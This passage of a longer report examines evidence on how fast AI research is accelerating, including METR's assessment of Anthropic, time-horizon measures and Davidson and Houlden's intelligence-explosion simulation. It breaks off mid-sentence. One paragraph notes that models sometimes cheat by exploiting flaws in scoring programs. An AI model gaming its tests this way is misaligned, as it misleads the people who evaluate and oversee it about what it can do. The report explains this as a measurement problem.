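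Even useful code speeds up research only to the extent that coding was holding it back. Suppose a project takes ten hours, five of them spent on coding. If coding becomes eight times faster, the project still takes about 5.6 hours, so it finishes only about 1.8 times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent on coding before AI | Overall speed if coding is 8 times faster | Overall speed if coding takes no time |
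|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 2.9 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 4.7 times | 10 times |

An eightfold rise in code is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of this model. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, one reader considered a team that spends half its time coding and needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, the team could do twice as much of the other work and would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase therefore means that much of the extra code has little value, or that code can partly replace other work. A team might build and test five rough versions of an idea instead of debating which one to build. The extra code would then be useful, but the benefit would be much less than eightfold.

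Anthropic's engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review has become a bottleneck. Staff also have far more new ideas and projects than they can pursue.

### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic has also tried to measure all of its AI research and development. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype, the R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the scale behind the index, which Epoch AI designed. At level 0, AI does none of the work. At level 3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Level 5 is full autonomy, from identifying a problem to putting the solution into use.

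Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model might overrate another model's contribution, or misjudge work that left few written records, such as a conversation in which researchers decided what to try next.

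The 26 per cent is also a share of work, not a speed. If that work no longer took any human time and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the work Claude leads.

### Experiments and judgement

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal and a program can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so a 52-fold gain here does not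 mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster.

Anthropic has also tested Claude on a less clearly defined problem, whether a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero meant that the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 100 per cent meant that it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week, while a group of Claude agents reached 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

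Research also depends on judging what to try next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestions in 51 per cent of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. But Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly, and in another 127 cases where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. The test is good evidence that newer models have better judgement than older ones, but it does not show that they have better judgement than researchers.

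OpenAI measures automation by the length of the tasks its systems can do. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites OpenAI's report that its systems routinely complete such tasks. However, Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention, so that success rate describes people and AI working together. OpenAI's claim also cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's 26 per cent, because you cannot tell from a task's length what share of all research such tasks make up.

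An independent test gave a less favourable result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and the models tested were no longer the newest by the autumn. But the results fit Anthropic's finding from its own work that Claude carries out experiments well and is weaker at choosing goals.

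Anthropic argues that this weakness may matter less than it seems. Major new ideas in AI have been years apart, and most progress has come from scaling systems up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. If people spent nearly all their time choosing directions, each could steer far more work. The argument is plausible for steady improvement, but poor choices of direction would waste more computing power as the number of experiments grows.

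### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the speed of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

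METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index statistically estimates the difficulty of its tests and the ability of the models together. Anthropic's version adds many tests of its own, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*. Scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR described this as roughly two years of earlier progress in one, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

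METR roughly estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the earlier pace is 1 and the present pace is 2, AI would supply about 0.8 of the increase. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It learned that Anthropic's research advances mostly through people using AI as an assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

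Employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. In March, 130 research staff had reported a fourfold gain from Mythos Preview. METR treated the October polls as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't produce equal gains for the company. The difference between 12 and 2 would make sense if employees were thinking of the tasks that AI had sped up most, while reviews, decisions and computing still took time.

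Before METR's assessment, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration, though its own estimates had been rising. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the published safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in that for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Still, the interval around METR's estimate starts at 1.5, so it can't establish that the pace has doubled, and one year is a short time for judging whether an acceleration is sustained.

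METR saw several ways its estimate could mislead. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in less structured work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. METR found no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

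Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but Anthropic could not change METR's main conclusions. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies do give it access to models.

### What public measures show

Anyone outside the laboratories has to judge the pace from released models. One measure is METR's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when a model has an even chance of completing it. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to about four. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it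 can't reliably measure longer horizons without new tasks.

The estimates are imprecise even below that limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, with an upper bound of more than 20 hours. METR attributed the high upper bound to limited data. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. METR later revised its tasks and method, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

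Models sometimes cheat on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, which makes their scores harder to interpret. Counting the task as a success overstates the model's ability, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat.

Time horizons do not clearly show a sudden acceleration in 2026. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Opus 4.6's horizon was slightly above the existing trend at a 50 per cent success rate and on or slightly below it at 80 per cent. He inferred from other test scores that Mythos Preview would have a 50 per cent horizon of about 40 hours, but this estimate extrapolates beyond what the time-horizon test can measure.

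Epoch AI's public index shows a similar pattern, with one clear acceleration in 2024 and a fairly steady pace afterwards. The best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024.

AI-written code can hardly explain the acceleration of 2024, because Claude still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025. New training methods are a likelier cause, especially those that teach models to reason step by step before answering. AI progress can evidently speed up a lot without much automation of research.

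Thezvi notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The case for a lasting acceleration in 2026 thus depends heavily on unreleased models. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), judged that OpenAI's results on real research tasks were flat, so on his reading OpenAI's data offer little support for an acceleration either. That is a reason to doubt that higher test scores always bring better research, though it is little evidence of what was happening at Anthropic.

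### More automation or more computing

A stronger feedback loop should make progress faster even when growth in chips and staff stays the same. The closest matches to this pattern so far are METR's finding on training computation and its view that AI's contribution has been growing. The share of work that Claude leads rose at about the right time, but that alone proves little, since a better model would take on more work even if research went no faster.

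Other observations are consistent with larger training runs being a cause. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that more or better pre-training contributed substantially to the jump in capability at Mythos Preview. Leaked information had described the model as part of a new tier larger than Opus. If pre-training was a substantial cause, the faster pace could be temporary. The estimate of the model's training computation, about 10²⁷ FLOP, is a guess based on Anthropic's total supply of chips, and it would put the model roughly on the industry's long-term trend rather than above it. METR's result makes it unlikely that training computation explains the whole year's progress, though it could still explain much of one jump.

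AI companies need chips to run agents as well as to train models. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If the company got more research done by running more agents, METR could reasonably attribute the gain to AI, but the gain would stop growing if the supply of chips did. Cunningham and colleagues' test of whether acceleration can sustain itself assumes fixed computation and staff, so doubling the pace of research while computation grows does not pass it. A single doubling could also be the lasting effect of a very useful tool. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the pace would have to keep rising with each new model used in the research.

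Test scores and time horizons can't separate these causes, because both rise whether a laboratory finds better algorithms or buys more chips. The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure progress. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most: how fast the laboratories' algorithms are becoming more efficient, how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

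In Tadepalli's model, the rate of efficiency progress matters most to whether a software-driven explosion can happen. Knowing that rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. None of his simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

Companies have reasons to keep such data secret. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster too.

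## How large would a software-driven explosion be?

In a 2025 simulation for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that if AI took over all the research at a leading AI company, better software alone would probably bring more than three years' worth of progress within a year. At the recent rate, three years of progress is about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. Six years' worth, a millionfold increase, is less likely but well within the simulation's range.

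The estimate applies only if full automation happens and nobody pauses to study the new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks.

### How the simulation works

The simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher at the company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. If the company had 1,000 researchers, it would then have 30,000 AI systems doing the work of 900,000 people. The company's computing power stays fixed from then on, so all further progress has to come from software, which here includes training data and the tools around a model.

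Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when improvements help research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. They estimated that, by this measure, software had recently been doubling every three months. Four inputs determine what happens after automation.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
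| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up compares software progress just after automation with the pace from 2020 to 2024. At the median, software doubles every 11 days instead of every three months. The median r of 1.2 starts from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden raised that estimate to allow for other kinds of improvement, then lowered it, partly because computation for experiments no longer grows. The distance to the limits is their estimate, based on human learning, of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, at one order a year. The last input, p, measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. If p is 0.3, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 23 per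 cent.

After each doubling of software, the simulation calculates how long the next one takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

With the median values, the second doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the first. If r is 3.6, it takes 14 per cent less time, and if r is 0.4, it takes 37 per cent more.

The simulation also lowers r by a fixed amount after each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limits of software. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to those limits, or after about two orders of magnitude. Progress then starts to slow, although it is still much faster than before automation. If r starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for nearly three quarters of the way. Davidson and Houlden said the assumption of a steady decline could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early because further progress needs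 huge experiments, or they might hold up until software is close to its limits.

### The results

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges.

| Progress at the recent rate | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden advised readers to take only the first digit seriously, which makes the one-year chances about 60 and 20 per cent. The table counts years of total AI progress, and they assumed that half of recent progress came from increased computation. With computation fixed, software has to provide that half too, so fitting three years of total progress into one requires software to improve at six times its recent pace.

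Allowing for the time it takes to retrain models changed Davidson and Houlden's one-year results by no more than two percentage points. Starting before full automation, with AI gradually taking over the research, raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32 per cent. They thought this was probably because an earlier start called for higher values of r and a greater distance to the limits.

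### What drives the spread

The range for the initial speed-up accounts for much of the spread in the results. If software progress jumped to a new pace at automation and then stayed there, a speed-up of 2 would bring one year's worth of total AI progress in the first year, a speed-up of 8 four years' worth and a speed-up of 32 sixteen. Davidson and Houlden treated each doubling within the range as equally likely, which at a constant pace gives a 60 per cent chance of at least three years' progress in the first year and a 17 per cent chance of at least ten.

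Those figures are almost the same as the simulation's. Self-improvement speeds up some runs and diminishing returns slow down others, and at these two thresholds the effects nearly cancel. The main result therefore depends more on how much faster research would go on the first day of full automation than on the feedback loop.

Evidence about that first day is mostly guesswork. Five AI researchers estimated the total effect, and their average answer implied that software progress would be ten times as fast. When they estimated each source of the speed-up separately, the average implied 28 times. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, researchers estimated how much they would slow down with less computation, and their answers implied 21 times. A standard economic formula gives 15 times. In that formula, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast,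 and having each of them think 30 times as fast makes it a further 5.5 times as fast.

Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements. Their low value of 2 now looks cautious, because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled by October 2026 with people still directing the research, although the company's computing power was also growing.

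The distance to the limits matters mainly for the most extreme outcomes. For ten years of progress to happen in one year, the limits must be at least ten orders of magnitude away and r must stay high for most of that distance. After readers objected that his ceiling was too low, Davidson raised the top of the range by six orders of magnitude and reran the simulation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, while the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed.

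The true uncertainty is wider than these ranges suggest, because some assumptions stay the same in every run. One is that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computation is exactly 1, so extra AI researchers always help. If extra researchers are little use without more full-sized experiments, as one version of Whitfill and Wu's model implies, the explosion could stop almost at once. Another assumption is that software keeps improving even if progress needs new data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes software progress to better algorithms or better data, and much of the past gain from data came from text that people had already put online. Automated researchers would have to produce new data themselves. Davidson has acknowledged this as one of the model's biggest weaknesses.

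### From years of progress to a millionfold gain

Davidson and Houlden convert years of progress into effective compute at the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year.

| Years of progress | Calculation | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10³ | 1,000 times |
| 6 | 10⁶ | 1 million times |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10 billion times |

The constant-pace calculation gives about a 35 per cent chance of at least six years' progress, and therefore a millionfold gain, in the first year. This estimate is rough because it leaves out feedback and limits.

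Davidson and Houlden used a conversion by Ryan Greenblatt to describe what a company would get from a millionfold gain. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt guessed that a tenfold increase in effective compute could provide three times as many AI systems, each 1.25 times as fast and 20 times higher in a ranking of human professionals. Moving from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 100th-best, for example, is a tenfold rise in rank.

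A millionfold gain is six tenfold steps:

- The number of systems rises by 3⁶, or 729 times, which Greenblatt rounded to 1,000.
- Speed rises by 1.25⁶, or about 4 times.
- Rank rises by 20⁶, or 64 million times, which is about eight orders of magnitude.

If the company starts with 30,000 expert-level AI systems that think 30 times as fast as people, it ends up with 30 million that think 120 times as fast as people. Multiplying number by speed gives labour equivalent to 900,000 people at the start and 3.6 billion at the end, a 4,000-fold increase. Each system is also more skilled by the end.

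Greenblatt's example starts with 20,000 AI systems at 50 times human speed and ends with 20 million at 200 times. Speed here means how much work a system completes in a given time, and only a factor of five in the starting speed comes directly from working faster. He added a factor of three for working all hours, two for better coordination, and two for using extra computation or a faster model when needed. These multiply to 60, which he rounded down to 50.

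### Why a million in efficiency is not a million in quality

A millionfold gain in effective compute does not mean a system thinks a million times better, partly because some of the gain may go into running more copies or making them faster.

Each tenfold increase in effective compute also seems to add about the same amount of quality. Greenblatt preferred to measure skill beyond the human range in standard deviations, a unit of distance from the average. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. He guessed that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 1.2 standard deviations, so a millionfold increase adds 7.2. An AI system that started slightly below the best human researchers would end up about six standard deviations above them, which is more than the gap between the best researcher and the median.

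Greenblatt's evidence for the rate is thin. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on human exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. The difference ranged from 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, an American university entrance exam, to 1.9 on a calculus exam. He got higher rates, of two to six standard deviations for each tenfold increase, from comparing human brain sizes and from how quickly a Go program improved during training. If those comparisons are a better guide, a millionfold gain would raise quality much more.

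Davidson and Houlden expressed the same gain as a rise in rank. They assumed that the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th-best in the world, or three orders of magnitude below the best. A rise of eight orders of magnitude is therefore 2.7 times the gap between that employee and the best. No human ranking extends that far, so Greenblatt suggested imagining many Earths and choosing the best person from all of them. Even this comparison eventually fails, because biology limits how much people can vary.

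A higher rank also does not show how much more useful a system would be. The best AI researchers seem to achieve far more than typical ones, which suggests extra skill is very valuable in AI research. But Greenblatt thought the benefits of more skill might diminish sharply just beyond the human range. In some other fields, a system much better than the best person might get only slightly better results.

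There is also a technical reason to doubt that the company could convert its training gains into more copies, higher speed and better quality all at once. Davidson and Houlden noted that making training four times as efficient cuts the compute needed to run a model of the same ability by a factor of between two and four. At the low end, a millionfold gain in training efficiency would allow only 1,000 times as many copies, with nothing left over for higher speed or quality. Greenblatt's combination includes all three, so it requires training gains to reduce the compute needed to run a model by more than this low-end estimate.

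However, the simulation could understate how much researchers' ability matters. It counts every improvement as extra copies, and one reader objected that a superhuman researcher might make discoveries that no number of ordinary researchers could. Davidson agreed that greater ability would probably drive most of the progress. He had estimated how many extra copies a small gain in ability is worth today and assumed that the same rate would hold at higher levels, but there are no data on whether it would.

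### How other forecasts compare

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a gain of similar size in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected automated researchers to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At his estimate of about half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of progress is five orders of magnitude, or a 100,000-fold gain. This equals five years of total AI progress on Davidson and Houlden's scale.

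Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Anthropic's experience supports his view that AI would do more and more of the research. But Claude led only about a quarter of the company's research and development in August 2026, so that experience cannot show whether he was right about what would happen after AI had taken over all of it.

Greenblatt's median forecast was that effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation. He assumed that it had been growing about 15-fold a year, so he counted this as roughly five years of progress, the same number as Aschenbrenner's forecast implies. The two forecasts still differ tenfold in effective compute because Greenblatt and Aschenbrenner assumed different annual growth rates.

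An earlier estimate used a different measure, mainly the rate at which AI would make discoveries and inventions. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) considered a rise to between 100 and 1,000 times the human level. If a thousandfold gain came entirely from speed, an AI system could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

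Loosemore and Goertzel thought faster hardware was the more reliable way to reach 1,000 times the human level, because signals between neurons are slow and improvements in "depth of thought" might run into unknown limits. They would have called even a century-long rise to that level an explosion of sorts, whereas the other forecasts concern a single year.

A thousandfold rise in the rate of discovery is also much harder to achieve than a thousandfold rise in effective compute. By Greenblatt's conversion, a thousandfold rise in effective compute gives only about 50 times as much labour, though each worker is also more skilled. Some research would still have to wait for experiments. Loosemore and Goertzel argued that experiments were unlikely to be the main limit, because research laboratories complained about a shortage of good scientists rather than slow experiments. Their argument is less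 convincing for AI laboratories, where researchers already compete for computing time to run experiments.

The book version of the article (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2012) was published with a reply that called a quick rise to 100 times the human level "quite a stretch". Loosemore and Goertzel declined to analyse a millionfold gain because they thought nobody could yet do so sensibly.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

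The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a more detailed model from the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates how long it would take to get from an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best people by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30 per cent chance that this would take less than a year and a 60 per cent chance that it would take less than three. His version of the model had produced 26 and 43 per cent, but he raised both figures, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy, and because AI might find research that needs less computation.

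Davidson and Houlden published their results before Lifland gave these figures, but they compared their results with the original *AI 2027* scenario and roughly estimated that its superintelligence would be ten years of progress beyond full automation. If the same distance applies to the newer model, Lifland's 30 per cent is somewhat higher than their 18 per cent chance of ten years of progress in one year. Much of the difference could come from hardware, since Lifland allowed for more and better chips and Davidson and Houlden did not.

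The two models also differ in what would drive an explosion. Davidson and Houlden rely mostly on past gains in efficiency. The AI Futures model gives most weight to research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, which matters most when computation is scarce. In the model's fastest runs, taste improves so quickly that each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips. In other runs, progress stalls until the company gets more computation.

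More detail has not made the model's forecasts precise. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) says that the AI Futures model has 33 parameters and that changing one of them could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, trusted the model even less on what would happen after that arrival.

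The AI Futures Project checked its *AI 2027* scenario against events in August 2026 and judged that AI was progressing about 70 to 90 per cent as fast as predicted. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the project's model now accounts for the training needed to put software improvements into use. By itself, this change should make the predicted explosion slower.

### What chips would add

Software is one of three feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues identified. AI could also design better chips, and AI-controlled robots could build more of them. More computation would allow better AI, which could improve chips and factories further.

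| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | training new models: months | about 50% |
| Chip technology | research at chip and chip-equipment companies | fitting out factories and making new chips: many months | about 65% |
| Chip production | building and running factories and their supply chains | building factories: years | about 80% |

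The slower loops are more likely to accelerate progress. Hardware research has had high returns. In production, twice as many robots can build twice as many machines, and progress accelerates if the robots also improve their own designs. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for the software and chip technology loops together, and about 90 per cent for all three. These odds are rough and leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

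The loops would probably start in order of speed, with software first, chip research second and chip production last. AI companies can collect data on their own researchers' work and test new software without building anything. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice and many experiments involve physical equipment. Chip production would also need advanced robots.

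Chip growth could be much slower than software growth at first. Davidson and colleagues noted that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about once a year, and used this as a rough estimate of how long it takes to double the number of chips. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in chips would take about ten years, whereas Davidson and Houlden thought software would probably deliver a thousandfold gain in effective compute in less than a year. Better chip designs and AI that helped build factories faster would shorten the wait.

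Extra chips would also help the software loop, because researchers could run more and larger experiments. Davidson suggested in an online discussion that growth in computation might make the late, slow part of a software explosion two or three times faster. He did not expect it to add much to total progress, because software progress slows fairly quickly once r is below 1.

Davidson and colleagues described three ways the loops could combine. In a gradual scenario, software and chip technology are not enough to accelerate progress, so the explosion has to wait for robots and factories. In a bumpy scenario, software improves quickly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and the hardware loops take over later. In a rapid scenario, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI greatly speeds up chip development and factory construction.

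A millionfold gain in effective compute is possible in all three scenarios, but the time it takes could differ by many years. In the bumpy scenario, software supplies the first thousandfold gain. If the remaining thousandfold had to come from more chips, and the number of chips kept doubling every year, the millionfold gain would arrive about a decade after the software burst.

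## How large could the gap be by 2050?

If AI reached human parity in 2032, steady progress in chips and algorithms could make human-level work between 1,500 and 70 billion times cheaper by 2050, even without a software explosion. If parity came in 2047, the work would be only 3 to 64 times cheaper by 2050. The size of the gap therefore depends mainly on when AI reaches parity and how quickly computing improves afterwards.

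### Which growth rate to use

Genewein and colleagues considered their estimate of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute conservative. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but Ho and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, put the rate at about sixfold. At that rate, effective compute would grow more than twentyfold a year.

The growth rates for hardware, investment and algorithms are all uncertain, and the errors compound. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. The 90 per cent interval for 2022 to 2024 is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. Over a decade, the low end would multiply computation by 58 and the high end by about 50 billion.

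Investment can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2050, so the cost of a fixed task is a better guide that far ahead. That cost falls at least fourfold a year even without growth in investment. If algorithms also stopped improving, only the 1.5-fold yearly gain from hardware would remain.

Genewein and colleagues expect falling costs to turn the work AI can already do into a commodity, even if the best systems stop improving. They call this "cognitive industrialization". But users may not get the whole saving, because more advanced systems might need much more computation, and attackers and defenders in computer security might spend whatever they save on running more AI against each other.

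### When might AI reach human parity?

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters define the milestone differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that set a demanding standard. AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

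The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the institute's panel would agree that such AI existed. Assuming this happened, the median expected year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75 per cent chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, also gave 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

The even chance of parity by 2050 assumes that parity happens this century. Multiplying it by the 80 per cent chance of that gives an overall chance of 40 per cent by 2050. The same calculation gives about 20 per cent by 2039. Both figures are approximate because they combine medians from people who disagreed.

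The research group AI Impacts uses a different standard, which is that machines must be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI researchers in the latest survey gave this an even chance of happening by 2042. The equivalent date was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. But for the automation of every occupation, the date in the latest survey was 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. AI Impacts thought differences in definitions and wording might account for part of it.

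AI Impacts published these results in September 2026, but the researchers answered the survey in December 2024. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 people. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because the survey recruited people through academic publications and these companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that forecasts could be too early because people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about its potential. The forecast also leaves out some possible delays. In the 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), it applied only if science continued undisrupted.

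Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect general AI sooner. In July 2026, their median forecast for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To count, a system must pass a range of cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The median was mid-2030 in February 2025, as MacAskill and Moorhouse noted, so it moved more than two years later during a period of rapid progress. A system could pass these tests and still be unable to replace skilled people in every occupation.

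The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, but they are for the automated coder, a narrower milestone because an AI system could replace a company's programmers without matching skilled people at most other work. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. The project shortened its timelines slightly again in its next update.

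The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported that the December 2025 version of the project's model put the automated coder in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034. He attributed the delay of about four years from the project's earlier dates to limits on electricity, data centres and chips that the new model took into account. The 2026 updates have since moved the expected date of the automated coder earlier.

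AI research could be automated before most other work. A GovAI paper gives several reasons: the work is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have detailed data on how their own staff do it. The paper argues that even full automation within the next few years should be taken seriously. If that happened, a software explosion could begin well before AI matched humans in other fields.

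80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years, but that none seemed especially reliable. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

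### The gain between parity and 2050

For a given date of parity, the gain by 2050 in orders of magnitude is:

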